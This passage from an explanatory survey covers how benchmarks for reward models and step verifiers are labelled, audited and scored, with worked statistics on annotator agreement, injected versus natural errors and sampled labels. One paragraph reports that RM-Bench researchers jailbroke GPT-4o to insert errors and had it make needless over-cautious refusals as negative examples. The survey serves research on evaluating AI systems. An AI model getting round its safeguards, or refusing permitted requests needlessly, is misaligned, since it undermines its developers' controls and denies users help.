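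The two experts for AgentProcessBench discussed the cases they disagreed on. Discussion quickly resolves cases where one person has missed a line in a tool's output, but the more confident person may also prevail when the other is right. Sun and colleagues instead gave disputed runs to two new people, who examined each run together and agreed on a verdict.

Hard2Verify's labels went through three reviews in sequence. If each reviewer caught half of the remaining mistakes, one in eight of the original mistakes would be left. But reviewers who start from an existing label may be inclined to accept it, so these reviews could catch fewer mistakes than three people labelling each proof from scratch. Labelling from scratch would have taken more work.

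### Measuring agreement with kappa

The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of items on which two annotators give the same label. For AgentProcessBench it was 89.1%, which left about 930 of the 8,509 steps to discuss.

Some of this agreement would have occurred by chance. About 63% of the final labels are +1, 5% are 0 and 32% are −1. Two people who assigned labels at random in these proportions would agree on about half of the steps. They would both choose +1 on about 40% of steps (0.63 × 0.63), both choose −1 on about 10%, and rarely both choose 0.

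Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Fan and colleagues report a kappa of 0.767. With observed agreement of 89.1%, this implies chance agreement of about 53%, since (0.891 − 0.532) / (1 − 0.532) = 0.767. The annotators therefore achieved about 36 of the 47 percentage points of agreement possible beyond chance. The 53% is slightly higher than the estimate from the final labels, perhaps because the annotators used +1 more often before they discussed their disagreements.

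The choice between raw agreement and kappa can change how reliable a set of labels looks. Li and colleagues report agreement of 0.88 to 0.92, but the main text of their paper doesn't name the statistic. In physics, where about 88% of their responses seem to be correct, two people labelling at random in that proportion would agree 79% of the time. Raw agreement of 0.90 would then mean a kappa of only 0.53, while a kappa of 0.90 would require raw agreement of about 98%.

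For OSReward, all three annotators agreed on 75% of the runs. There were only two possible verdicts, so on each of the other runs two annotators agreed and one differed, which means one of the three pairs matched. The average pairwise agreement is therefore 75% plus a third of 25%, or 83.3%. Sun and colleagues report this figure and a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.797, an agreement measure related to kappa that works for any number of annotators.

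The standard formula for alpha can't produce a value this high from these labels. With two possible verdicts, chance agreement is at least 50%, so alpha can be at most (0.833 − 0.5) / 0.5, or 0.67. Sun and colleagues call their value "calibrated", so it presumably includes some adjustment. It shouldn't be compared directly with the 0.767 for AgentProcessBench.

Agreement statistics such as kappa do not measure whether labels are correct. Two annotators who learned the same mistaken rule in training will agree every time they apply it, which raises their kappa.

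### What disappears with the disputed items

The solutions that Zheng and colleagues kept give an idea of what was in the roughly 30% they discarded. The table shows how often the first three annotators agreed and how often all five were needed to get three matching answers.

| Source | Flawed solutions, first three agreed | Flawed solutions, five needed | Sound solutions, first three agreed | Sound solutions, five needed |
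|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 66.7% | 12.1% | 95.9% | 0.5% |
| MATH | 59.4% | 16.2% | 91.9% | 3.4% |
| OlympiadBench | 52.8% | 23.1% | 85.0% | 5.9% |
| Omni-MATH | 47.8% | 26.6% | 80.1% | 6.2% |

Annotators agreed less often on harder problems, and much less often on flawed solutions than on sound ones. The lower agreement on flawed solutions is partly due to the answer format, since annotators who agree that a solution is wrong can still name different steps. More than a quarter of the flawed Omni-MATH solutions needed a fifth annotator to reach three matching answers. Many similar solutions probably never reached three, and these would have made up much of the discarded 30%.

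Keeping only solutions on which three annotators agree can affect benchmark scores because it removes more of the unclear solutions. In a hypothetical pool of 500 clear and 500 unclear solutions, each annotator gives the right answer 95% of the time on the clear ones and half the time on the unclear ones, where the wrong answers are too scattered for three to match. With up to five annotators per solution, nearly all of the clear solutions would be kept, but only about 250 of the unclear ones. Unclear solutions would fall from half of the pool to a third of the benchmark.

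Suppose a critic model gives the right answer for 95% of the clear solutions and 60% of the unclear ones. It would be correct on 77.5% of the original pool but score 83% on the benchmark. Discarding solutions makes the labels more trustworthy, but the score no longer reflects the critic's accuracy on the full set of solutions that the generators wrote.

Sun and colleagues kept more of their disputed cases. The annotators disagreed on 282 runs, which went to senior reviewers. The reviewers discarded 109 runs that still had quality problems, about 10% of all those annotated, and many of the disputed runs they kept went into OSReward-Hard. When they re-examined 373 candidates for that harder set, they found 18 plainly wrong labels, about 5%. The rate for the whole benchmark is probably lower because the candidates were mostly difficult runs, but the other 646 runs didn't go through this extra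 check.

A builder could also publish every annotator's answer with the final label. Users could then compare a scorer's results on unanimous and disputed items, and decide how much weight to give the disputed ones.

### Reference solutions as an aid

A reference solution makes labelling easier, but it can make a valid alternative look wrong. Suppose the reference for the cosine problem subtracts 360° from 568° to get 208°, then uses symmetry to reach 152°. Another solver might subtract 720° to get −152° and use cos(−152°) = cos 152°. This solution is correct and shorter, but an annotator comparing the two line by line would look for 208° and might suspect a gap.

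The risk that annotators will reject a valid but unfamiliar method is greater for the proofs in Hard2Verify, because two valid proofs of one theorem may have almost nothing in common. Zheng and colleagues tried to limit this risk by telling annotators to verify each step of the solution they were labelling. Benchmark builders could also have annotators label a solution before seeing the reference, then record every change they make afterwards. These records would show how much the reference helps, and someone could check whether annotators had corrected mistakes or rejected a valid method.

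### Labels from models as an aid

In pilot studies for AgentProcessBench, people labelled complicated runs inconsistently, so Fan and colleagues gave the annotators step labels from DeepSeek-V3.2, GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, along with the official solutions. They told the annotators to check every step themselves rather than accept the models' labels.

Annotators who see a plausible label first may anchor on it and look less hard for reasons to reject it. The benchmark would then partly measure agreement with three models. Fan and colleagues argue that the experts judged independently, because the final labels matched each model's on only 66.9% to 72.1% of steps.

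This range doesn't show whether the models' labels influenced the annotators, because nobody knows how often the annotators would have matched the models without seeing those labels. Suppose they would have matched one of the models on 60% of steps. If they then adopted its label on a quarter of the remaining 40%, the match would rise to 70%, well within the reported range, and one label in ten would have changed because of the model.

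The benchmark's results are somewhat better evidence that the annotators judged independently. When Fan and colleagues later tested models as judges, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5.2 scored 71.4% and 70.1%, while Gemini-3-Flash-Preview, whose labels the annotators never saw, scored 78.3% with minimal reasoning. If the annotators had mostly copied the labels they were shown, DeepSeek and GPT should have had a clear advantage. A milder influence is still possible, since Gemini may be a good enough judge to score higher despite it.

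As a control, Fan and colleagues had a separate group of annotators label 100 randomly chosen runs without seeing the models' labels. This group matched the original labels on 84.06% of steps. The researchers compare this with the 89.1% agreement between the original annotators, and conclude that the models' labels probably made the work easier without introducing much bias.

The check rules out a large effect, but the five-point gap has more than one possible explanation. The new group may have made more mistakes because it had less help, or the original annotators may have agreed with each other more often because the same model labels influenced them both. A cleaner test would be to plant some wrong labels among the models' labels and count how many of the planted ones the annotators accept.

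Rosset and colleagues' outside annotators agreed much more closely with the Universal Verifier after reading its verdict, which suggests that a model can strongly influence annotators. Some of the changes presumably corrected oversights, and others may have been deference to the model. The annotators saw a finished verdict with its reasoning, which is probably more persuasive than three sets of labels that often conflict.

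### Auditing labels after the fact

To estimate how many finished labels are wrong, an auditor should re-check a random sample. Li and colleagues drew 200 questions from each subject for their re-check, 800 in all. If such a check found errors in 5% of the 800, the rate for the whole benchmark would probably be between 3.5% and 6.5%. To find as many errors as possible, an auditor should instead look where errors are likely, but the resulting count can't be used to estimate the overall rate.

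*First-Order In-Context Shapley* (Song, Watson and colleagues, 2026) reports an audit of the second kind, on the 8,552 pairs in the test set of HH-RLHF, Anthropic's collection of human choices between chatbot responses. The researchers used language models to find and judge suspicious labels and collected no new labels from people.

The researchers first measured the likelihood that a language model, Qwen3.5-9B, assigned to each recorded choice. They then measured how much that likelihood changed when the model was shown a similar conversation and its recorded choice as an example, repeating this for each of the 15 most similar conversations. An unusual average change suggested that people had treated similar conversations inconsistently. The researchers gave Gemini 3.1 Pro each of the 450 most extreme pairs, along with the similar conversation that conflicted with it most, and asked whether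 either label was objectively wrong.

Some of the errors are hard to dispute. In one conversation, a user who has been drinking claims to be fine to drive. One response advises against driving drunk and offers to call a car. The other, which is recorded as better, suggests that the user try driving first to see how it goes.

Gemini confirmed 191 errors. The researchers then ran the same pairs through Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4.8. At least two of the three models confirmed 118 errors, and all three confirmed 38, about a fifth of the original 191.

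Song and colleagues attribute the disagreement mainly to strictness, but the models also often disagreed about which labels were wrong. Gemini found a wrong label in 38.4% of the comparisons, Llama in 35.0% and Claude in 25.2%. If the models had differed only in strictness, Gemini would have found a wrong label in every comparison where Claude did, and the two would have agreed about 87% of the time. No two of the models agreed more than 68% of the time. Corrected for chance, their average agreement is a kappa of about 0.2, far below that of the annotators for AgentProcessBench.

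The total number of errors in the test set remains very uncertain. The 38 unanimous cases are only 0.4% of the labels, but the arbiters looked only at the suspicious pairs and the conversations compared with them. When Gemini judged randomly chosen pairs by the same method, it found fault with 18.4% of them, compared with 31.5% of the suspicious ones. If 18.4% of all the labels were wrong, there would be about 1,570 errors. That estimate depends on one model, the one that found fault most often of the three. Its instructions also put harmlessness ahead of helpfulness, so it could have counted a choice as an error because the annotator had different priorities.

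As further evidence, Song and colleagues had three smaller models choose between the responses. These models disagreed with the recorded choice on 73% to 83% of the 191 confirmed errors, compared with about 37% of the whole test set. The whole test set is a poor baseline, because the audit had selected pairs whose labels a language model flagged as suspicious. On flagged pairs that Gemini had cleared, the smaller models still disagreed with the label 53% to 61% of the time. Gemini's verdict therefore adds some information, but the way the researchers selected the pairs explains much of the difference. The models may also share preferences that people don't have. People could test this by relabelling the 191 cases, mixed with cleared ones, without seeing any verdicts.

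Correcting the labels had little effect on overall accuracy. A model trained on the original data scored 68.45% on the original test set. After the researchers reversed 142 labels and removed the remaining confirmed errors, it scored 69.18%.

### What wrong labels do to a score

If 5% of a benchmark's labels are wrong, a perfect verifier scores 95%. On 1,000 responses, it gives 1,000 correct verdicts, and the benchmark marks 50 of them as mistakes. More generally, suppose a verifier judges a share *a* of responses correctly, and its mistakes are unrelated to the wrong labels. It agrees with the label when both are right or both are wrong, so its expected score is

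0.95a + 0.05(1 − a) = 0.05 + 0.9a

If 5% of the labels are wrong, a verifier that is right 90% of the time scores 86%, and one that is right 80% of the time scores 77%. The gap between them shrinks from ten points to nine, which matters little when verifiers are far apart. But wrong labels can reverse a ranking near the top of the scale, where a verifier that reproduces the annotators' mistakes could score 98% while a perfect one scores 95%.

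A verifier's high score can put an upper limit on a benchmark's label error rate. AutoVerifier scored 96.8% on the main set of VerifyBench by Yan and colleagues. Unless AutoVerifier tends to make the same mistakes as the annotators, at most about 3.2% of the labels can be wrong, because even a perfect verifier would be marked wrong on every mislabelled item.

Labelling errors do more harm when a score depends on several labels. If a proof has ten correct steps and annotators mislabel 5% of steps at random, the chance that all ten labels are right is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. A perfect verifier would accept every step, but about 40% of the time the benchmark would wrongly record that it had missed a flaw in the proof. The proofs in Hard2Verify have 9.3 steps on average, so the three rounds of review by Pandit and colleagues were a sensible use of the annotators' time.

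If an auditor rereads only the items where the best verifiers disagree with the labels, the audit favours those verifiers. Each correction can only raise their scores, and the errors they share with the annotators go uncorrected. The auditor can avoid this by also rereading a random sample of the items where the verifiers and the labels agree.

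## Labels and errors made by models

Benchmark builders often don't have time to reread labels, so they give some of the work to language models. Papers call the results "synthetic", a word that covers three procedures. Any of them could produce or label the flawed solution about Jeff and Brad, which goes from 5x = 100 to x = 25.

To make an *injected error*, the builder gives a model a correct solution and tells it to replace x = 20 with something wrong, so the builder knows which step is wrong. A *model-assigned label* starts from a mistake that a model made while trying to solve the problem. A second model reads the solution and identifies the wrong step. A *sampled label* can start from the same mistake, but a model continues the solution several times from each step, and a program counts how many continuations end in 80.

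A benchmark can combine these methods. For example, the factuality domain of RewardBench 2 includes some injected errors and uses labels from two model judges.

### Injecting errors: PRMBench

To build *PRMBench*, Song, Su and colleagues (2025) took PRM800K solutions whose steps were all correct and had GPT-4o rewrite each one to contain a particular kind of fault. The benchmark has 6,216 items and 83,456 step labels, about 45 times as many step labels as Hard2Verify. The table lists the nine categories of fault, with scores for a trained process reward model (Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B), a general model (Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking) and people. The score combines performance on correct and faulty steps, and guessing gives about 50.

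| Category | Change to the solution | Qwen PRM | Gemini | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-redundancy | Unnecessary steps | 50.4 | 68.5 | 80.2 |
| Non-circular logic | The argument returns to an earlier step | 58.8 | 63.8 | 81.7 |
| Empirical soundness | A claim contradicts an established fact | 73.7 | 72.9 | 84.8 |
| Step consistency | Two steps contradict each other | 71.1 | 71.3 | 85.0 |
| Domain consistency | A rule from another area, invalid here | 72.2 | 71.0 | 81.3 |
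| Confidence invariance | A false claim stated with great confidence | 78.6 | 71.8 | 86.1 |
| Prerequisite sensitivity | A necessary condition is missing | 60.3 | 60.3 | 81.6 |
| Deception resistance | A subtly altered statement that looks right | 71.2 | 65.7 | 82.1 |
| Multi-solution consistency | None: a different, correct solution | 99.4 | 99.8 | 96.2 |

The categories give a developer more information than a single score would. The Qwen model detects confident falsehoods fairly well but often overlooks missing conditions. Its score on redundancy is no better than guessing, but this may not be a fault. Training a model to reject false steps does not teach it to reject true but unnecessary ones, which ProcessBench would count as correct.

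Gemini and o1-mini had the highest overall score among the models, 68.8, compared with 83.8 for people. The human figure is rough because each category's human score comes from one person's judgments of 50 items. Three volunteers with bachelor's degrees or the equivalent judged 450 items in total, each covering three categories.

Some disagreements between the volunteers and the labels may be due to wrong labels. Five volunteers checked 10% of the benchmark and found the alteration correct and reasonable in over 92% of cases. If that sample was representative, up to about 500 items could contain a faulty alteration.

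One published item shows how injecting an error can produce misleading labels. The task is to calculate (1 + cos π/8)(1 + cos 3π/8)(1 + cos 5π/8)(1 + cos 7π/8). The solution correctly reduces this to sin²(π/8) × sin²(3π/8), which equals 1/8. The altered version then adds the two sines when it should multiply them, and the benchmark labels steps 8 to 15 as wrong. But step 9 is only the formula sin a + sin b = 2 sin((a + b)/2) cos((a − b)/2), and step 14 is the remark that adding the sines doesn't help with the product. Both are true. The labels mark the passage that GPT-4o changed, so a verifier that judged each statement by itself would lose points for accepting these two steps.

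The solution ends with the remark that "the mistake" didn't change the value of x. A model that hadn't detected its mistake would be unlikely to mention it, and a verifier could use the remark to spot the error without following any of the trigonometry.

### Changing content and style separately: RM-Bench

Injection also lets a builder change only one property of a response. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) uses this to separate a response's content from its style. In its opening example, a correct response says that Schrödinger's cat illustrates quantum superposition, and a wrong one is identical except that it says "entanglement". One reward model gave the correct response 4.48 and the wrong one 4.47. Adding a clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics to the wrong response raised its score to 4.66.

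For the chat part of the benchmark only, the researchers used a jailbreak to get GPT-4o to insert factual errors into its own answers to factual questions. Annotators then checked both versions and dropped the prompt if either failed. The published statistics list 129 remaining prompts out of 519 (the paper's text gives 183), so most prompts failed this check.

The 529 mathematics items and 228 programming items contain natural errors. For each item, the researchers sampled several GPT-4o answers and used reference answers or software tests to pick a correct one and an incorrect one. The 441 safety items pair proper refusals with harmful answers from an uncensored model, or helpful answers with needless refusals from GPT-4o instructed to be over-cautious.

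GPT-4o then produced three versions of every response: a short one, a detailed one in plain text, and a detailed one with formatting such as headings and lists. Pairing each version of the correct response with each version of the incorrect one gives nine comparisons. The correct response has the more elaborate style in three "easy" comparisons, the styles match in three "normal" ones, and the incorrect response has the more elaborate style in three "hard" ones. The table shows accuracy for three reward models that the researchers tested in 2024.

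| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0 | 74.7 | 46.6 | 70.1 |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 81.0 | 71.4 | 56.1 | 69.5 |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 57.5 | 67.6 | 69.4 | 64.8 |

Skywork had the highest average of the nearly 40 reward models tested, at 70.1, but its accuracy fell by 42 points between the easy and hard comparisons. On hard comparisons in mathematics, where the errors are natural, it chose the correct answer only 28.4% of the time. SOLAR, which averaged 64.8, has the opposite bias and does better when the wrong response is longer. A developer could not detect either bias from the averages alone.

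The short versions are a weak point because GPT-4o wrote them by summarising the detailed ones, and a summary can leave out the sentence that contains the error. Both responses would then be correct, and the reward model would have no error to detect. The hard comparisons are designed to mislead reward models with style, so the 46.6% result doesn't estimate their error rate on ordinary pairs.

### How injected errors compare with natural ones

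Builders who inject errors know where each error is and what kind it is, and they can produce more items without waiting for a model to make the kind of mistake they need. Song and colleagues used much the same method to make another 5,504 items in physics, chemistry and biology.

Pandit and colleagues object that injected errors may not resemble the ones models make by themselves. There is reason to expect a difference, because a model that misinterprets a problem tends to base its whole solution on that mistake, so the steps are consistent with each other. An injected error is added to a solution that was originally correct, and a verifier may detect that it doesn't fit the steps around it.

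The position of the error can differ too. In PRMBench, solutions average 13.4 steps and the first faulty step is, on average, step 7.8. Natural errors in ProcessBench are mostly in the first few steps, and the solutions are somewhat shorter. This difference could affect scores, because some process reward models, including Math-Shepherd-7B, caught more of PRMBench's later errors than of its early ones.

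The most direct evidence comes from the RewardBench 2 team, who found that natural errors were harder for reward models, but their finding concerns false statements in answers to users' questions. Scores from separate papers allow a rougher comparison for mathematical steps. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026) lists ProcessBench results for several models that also appear in PRMBench.

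| Verifier | PRMBench, injected errors | ProcessBench, natural errors |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 66.8 | 61.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 65.5 | 73.5 |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 65.1 | 42.1 |
| RLHFlow-PRM-Mistral-8B | 54.4 | 28.4 |
| Math-Shepherd-7B | 47.0 | 31.5 |

The Qwen and Skywork models are less than half a point apart on PRMBench, which uses injected errors, and 31 points apart on ProcessBench, which uses natural ones. These results don't establish that injected errors hide a large difference in skill, because the tasks differ too. Models must judge every step in PRMBench, but only have to find the first wrong step in ProcessBench.

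Hard2Verify uses natural errors for both tasks, which helps separate the two explanations. On this benchmark, the Qwen model led Skywork by 8 points when judging every step (42.4 to 34.1) and by 24 when naming the first error (32.5 to 8.4). The task therefore probably accounts for a good part of the 31 points. A cleaner study would collect natural errors from one set of models, inject errors into the same models' correct solutions to the same problems, and have the same people label both by one rule.

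### When the labeller and the judge share blind spots

If a model assigns the labels, the benchmark includes its mistakes. These mistakes distort the results most when the judge being tested resembles the labeller.

When a model labels a benchmark, a judge that shares more of the model's mistakes scores higher than an equally accurate judge that shares fewer. Suppose a model labels 100 responses as correct or incorrect and gets 10 wrong. Two judges also get 10 wrong each. The first is from the same model family as the labeller and shares six of its mistakes, while the second shares only one. The first judge disagrees with the labels on eight responses, four where only the labeller was wrong and four where only the judge was, so it scores 92%. The second disagrees on 18 and scores 82%.

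The size of this effect depends on how many mistakes the models share. A training experiment gives some indication. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) had Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct judge the steps of 860,000 solutions, then trained a 7-billion-parameter process reward model on those labels. Both models have been tested on ProcessBench, which people labelled. The table gives the percentage of flawed solutions in which each model found the first wrong step, and the percentage of sound solutions each accepted.

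| Source | Flawed, labeller | Flawed, trained model | Sound, labeller | Sound, trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 62.8 | 44.0 | 96.9 | 99.0 |
| MATH | 46.3 | 33.5 | 93.1 | 94.8 |
| OlympiadBench | 38.7 | 24.7 | 92.6 | 97.1 |
| Omni-MATH | 36.6 | 22.3 | 90.9 | 95.4 |

The labeller and the trained model are both lenient, the trained model more so. If a benchmark had used the labeller's verdicts, about 63% of the flawed Omni-MATH solutions would have had the wrong label, and the trained model would probably have scored much better than it does against human labels. Their shared leniency doesn't prove that the trained model learned it from the labeller, because a model that Zhang and colleagues trained on human labels was also lenient, though less so. Comparing the labeller's and the trained model's mistakes item by item would show how many they share.

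PRMBench provides another way to check whether models have an advantage on errors they wrote, because GPT-4o wrote most of the benchmark's errors and was also evaluated on it. GPT-4o caught 58.2% of the faulty steps, compared with 49.8% for Gemini, but it also accepted fewer of the correct steps, so it may simply be stricter. Its overall score was slightly below those of Gemini and o1-mini, so any such advantage was small.

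RewardBench 2 required two models from different developers to agree, which removes mistakes that only one of them makes but leaves in those they share. A builder who suspects shared mistakes could have models from two families and a group of people label the same few hundred items, then check whether the ranking of judges depends on who or what labelled the items.

### Estimating a label by sampling

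Sampled labels avoid asking any model for its opinion of a step. The technique, Monte Carlo estimation, needs only problems with known answers. A model receives the problem and the solution up to a certain step, and writes K independent continuations. If c of them reach the reference answer, there are two common ways to set the label:

soft label = c / K

hard label = 1 if c is at least 1, and 0 otherwise

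Models can repair a wrong step and still reach the right answer, although this labelling method assumes that doing so should be hard. Suppose a model continues Jeff and Brad's problem eight times from the step x = 25. In three continuations, it multiplies 25 by 4 and answers 100. In the other five, it finds that 100 + 25 is more than the 100 dollars available, corrects x to 20 and answers 80. The wrong step therefore gets a soft label of 5/8, or 0.625, and a hard label of 1, meaning "correct".

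Xie and colleagues show the effect on a reward model trained with such labels. The problem is to add the smallest and largest prime factors of 10,101. The solution divides by 3 and then by 7 to get 481, wrongly treats 481 as prime, and answers 3 + 481 = 484. Since 481 is 13 × 37, the correct answer is 3 + 37 = 40. The reward model gave the step about 481 a score of 88.9 out of 100.

Correct steps can also get bad labels. On a hard problem, a model might succeed only 10% of the time from a correct step. All eight continuations then fail with probability 0.9⁸, or 43%, and the step gets the hard label 0. Using 64 continuations would reduce this to about 0.1%, but it would also make wrong steps more likely to be labelled correct. If the model recovers from a wrong step 10% of the time, that step is labelled correct in 57% of cases with eight continuations and in 99.9% with 64. Soft labels don't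 help here, because both steps would get a value of about 0.1.

A stronger model doesn't solve the problem either, because it fails less often after correct steps but also recovers more often from wrong ones. Xie and colleagues compared hard labels from seven Qwen models with human labels from PRM800K and found that they matched on only 61% to 66.5% of steps. Labels from a general model with 32 billion parameters matched on 63.1%, compared with 65.5% for a mathematics model with 1.5 billion.

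Jia and colleagues point out that a sampled label reflects the expected success of what comes after a step, not whether the step is correct. Expected success, which researchers call the *value* of a position, is useful for choosing which partial solution to continue. CUARewardBench deliberately defines good computer actions by their effect on the chance of success. Problems arise when a developer treats the value as a measure of correctness.

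### Three kinds of label in training

Zhang and colleagues trained the same 7-billion-parameter model on sampled labels, on model-assigned labels and on the human labels of PRM800K. The sampled and model-assigned labels were for the same 860,000 solutions. The scores below are for finding the first error on ProcessBench, and the average covers all four of its sources.

| Labels | Solutions | GSM8K | Omni-MATH | Average |
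|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled, eight continuations per step | 860,000 | 74.0 | 19.8 | 40.1 |
| Assigned by Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 860,000 | 60.9 | 36.1 | 46.5 |
| Human | 264,000 | 68.2 | 44.3 | 56.5 |

Sampled labels were best on school arithmetic, where the sampling model can usually finish a problem from a correct step and a wrong step seldom leads to a right answer. They were worst on Omni-MATH, where a model trained on them found the first error in 12.1% of the flawed solutions and accepted only 54.4% of the error-free ones. Both failures would be expected if the labels marked some wrong steps as correct and some correct steps as wrong.

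The sampled and model-assigned labels cover the same solutions, so the comparison between them is fair. The human labels cover different solutions, which may explain some of their lead. When the researchers used the three models to choose among eight solutions, the order was reversed, but the averages were within one percentage point (65.9%, 65.3% and 64.9%).

Zhang and colleagues then kept only the solutions for which the sampled and model-assigned labels agreed on where the first error was. About 40% remained, and a model trained on them did about as well on ProcessBench as one trained on all the model-assigned labels. Agreement between these two methods is more informative than agreement between two similar judges, because the methods fail for different reasons. A model reading a solution can overlook a mistake, while sampled continuations can correct the mistake or go wrong at a later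 step.

Hard and soft labels gave similar results on unfiltered data, but hard labels were clearly better on filtered data. Zhang and colleagues suggest that noise in the unfiltered data had hidden the difference.

The released model, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, was trained on about 1.5 million filtered solutions. It scores 73.5 on ProcessBench, compared with 56.5 for the model trained on human labels. Automatic labels can therefore be better for training than expert labels if there are many more of them and a second method has removed the worst.

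Zhang and colleagues discard bad labels, but Xie and colleagues try to correct them. They use a language model to check whether each continuation that reached the right answer did so by revising the step in question. If it did, they count that continuation as a failure. In the Jeff and Brad example, all five successes depended on changing x = 25, so the label would become "wrong". When a 7-billion-parameter model did the checking, agreement with the human labels rose to between 66.7% and 69.3%.

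The researchers deal with some of the remaining label errors during training. They train a reward model on the corrected labels, score every step with it, and replace any label that is far from the model's score with that score. They then repeat the process with a smaller tolerance each time. The average score on ProcessBench was 30.4 with raw sampled labels, 44.3 after the corrections and 57.4 after the repeated training. The last figure is close to what Zhang and colleagues got from human labels, although the two projects trained on different solutions.

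Letting a model overwrite its own training labels is risky, because a confident mistake can replace a correct label and then become harder to remove. Checking for this requires labels from another source, which Xie and colleagues had in ProcessBench. Jia and colleagues avoid sampled labels. They took a public set of solutions with sampled step labels, discarded those labels and kept only whether each final answer was right. Their model estimates, after each step, the probability that the solution already contains an error. Training compares a weighted average of these estimates, in which the highest count most, with whether the final answer was right. This avoids the computation needed for sampling, but it treats every solution with a right answer as free of errors, and on Olympiad problems such solutions often contain errors.

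### Choosing a source of labels

The next table sets the costs beside the available evidence on errors. The error figures measure different things, so they don't rank the methods.

| Source | Work | Labels produced | Evidence on errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, natural errors | Over 500 hours for Hard2Verify | 1,860 steps | Experts disagree; ProcessBench discarded about 30% of solutions |
| Injected errors | GPT-4o rewrote solutions; people checked 10% of PRMBench | 83,456 steps | Just under 8% of checked alterations were faulty |
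| Model-assigned | One model judged the steps of every solution | Steps of 860,000 solutions | The labeller missed or misplaced 37% of first errors on GSM8K and 63% on Omni-MATH |
| Sampled | Eight continuations per step | About 1 million steps for Xie and colleagues | 33.5% to 39% of labels differed from people's |

Labelling all of PRMBench by hand would have taken more than 22,000 hours at the pace of Hard2Verify, though the work would go faster because PRMBench's problems are easier. Sampling needs no annotators but a great deal of computing. Sampling eight continuations for each of a million steps produces about eight million partial solutions, and *R-PRM* (2025) lists the computing required among the method's drawbacks, along with bias and noise.

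Injected errors are useful for diagnosing specific weaknesses, such as whether a verifier fails to detect missing conditions or a reward model prefers an answer just because it is longer. These tests need items that differ only in the respect being tested. However, injected errors are a poor basis for estimating how many of a policy's real mistakes a verifier will catch.

Model-assigned labels are good enough for sorting a large pool of examples and for much of the training data, and they can be used in a benchmark if people check them. The checkers should record which judges agreed with the wrong labels, since a judge that does so unusually often shares a blind spot with the labelling model, and this raises its score.

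Sampled labels are useful for training, especially after filtering, and for guiding a search through partial solutions. But about a third of them contradict human annotators, so they should not be used as the answer key for a test of step correctness. A small set of natural errors labelled by experts is better for that purpose than a large set labelled automatically, because automatic methods must themselves be checked against expert labels.

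## How scores are computed

Once the labels are fixed, the tester needs a rule that turns a scorer's outputs into a number. The rule determines what a scorer could get by guessing, so a score of 50% can be no better than chance under one rule and well above chance under another.

### Pair accuracy

For reward models, Yan and colleagues write the usual rule as follows:

pair accuracy = pairs in which R(q, better) > R(q, worse) / all pairs

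Suppose a reward model scores the better and worse responses in four pairs as 2.1 and 0.4, 7.0 and 6.9, −1.0 and −3.0, and 0.2 and 5.0. It ranks three of the four pairs correctly, so its accuracy is 75%, compared with 50% for guessing. The narrow win in the second pair counts as much as the clear ones, and the 4.8-point loss in the fourth counts the same as a 0.1-point loss would.

Pair accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, so a reward model can have high accuracy even if its few mistakes are enormous. Such mistakes could do damage in reinforcement learning.

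The formula requires the better response to score strictly higher, so a scorer that gave every response a 7 would get 0%, not 50%. Ties are rare with trained reward models, which output decimals, but common with language models that rate responses from 1 to 10.

### Best-of-four accuracy

In five of RewardBench 2's six domains, a scorer passes an item if it scores the one correct response above the three incorrect ones, so random guessing would pass about 25% of items.

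The three comparisons on each item are linked because, as in RewardMATH, they share one correct response. A reward model that underrates that response will probably rank several wrong ones above it. If the comparisons were independent, a reward model that wins 90% of them would pass 0.9³ = 73% of items. For random scores, which win each comparison half the time, the same calculation gives 12.5%, but the correct response ranks first of the four 25% of the time.

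With 90% pair accuracy, the best-of-four score could be anywhere from 70% to 90%. It is 70% if each lost comparison is on a different item, and 90% if every item with a lost comparison has three.

A score can also fall far below chance. Malik and colleagues deliberately trained one reward model on reversed preferences, and it averaged 6.1 on the benchmark. Random scoring would do much better, so the model had learned to distinguish good responses from bad ones but ranked them in reverse.

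Malik and colleagues test general language models in two ways. In one, the model sees all four responses and picks the best. In the other, it rates each response separately from 1 to 10. If the correct response ties for first place, the model gets half a point for a two-way tie, a third for a three-way tie, and a quarter for a four-way tie. A model that rated everything 7 would score 25%, the same as guessing. Under the strict rule that Kim and colleagues used for RewardMATH, it would score zero.

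The published score for each general model is the better of its two results. Trained reward models get only one attempt, so taking the better result could partly explain a general model's narrow lead over one of them.

### The ties score

The ties domain has several right answers per question, so best-of-four accuracy doesn't apply. Malik and colleagues combine two tests in a weighted score. The first is whether every right answer scores above every wrong one. The second compares two gaps:

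lowest right − highest wrong > highest right − lowest right

For "Name a color of the rainbow", suppose a reward model gives red 5.0, green 4.6, violet 4.2 and the wrong answer brown 2.9. It passes both tests, because violet, the lowest-scoring right answer, beats brown by 1.3, and the right answers differ by at most 0.8. A second model gives the same answers 6.0, 4.4, 3.0 and 2.5. It passes the first test but fails the second, because the gap between red and violet (3.0) is larger than the gap between violet and brown (0.5). Training a policy on these scores would push it more strongly toward always answering "red" than away from wrong answers.

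Random guessing rarely passes the first test. With three right and three wrong answers, a random order has a 1 in 20 chance of ranking every right answer above every wrong one. With seven right and three wrong, the chance is 1 in 120.

Unlike pair accuracy, the second test depends on the size of the scores. Adding a constant to every score, or doubling them all, does not change the result. Replacing each of the first model's scores x with exp(x) would keep their order, but the gap between right and wrong answers would become 48.5 and the spread among right answers 81.7, so the model would fail the test.

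Coarse ratings can help here, although they lower a general model's score on best-of-four items. A judge that gives every right answer a 9 and every wrong answer a 2 passes both tests.

### Accuracy on single responses

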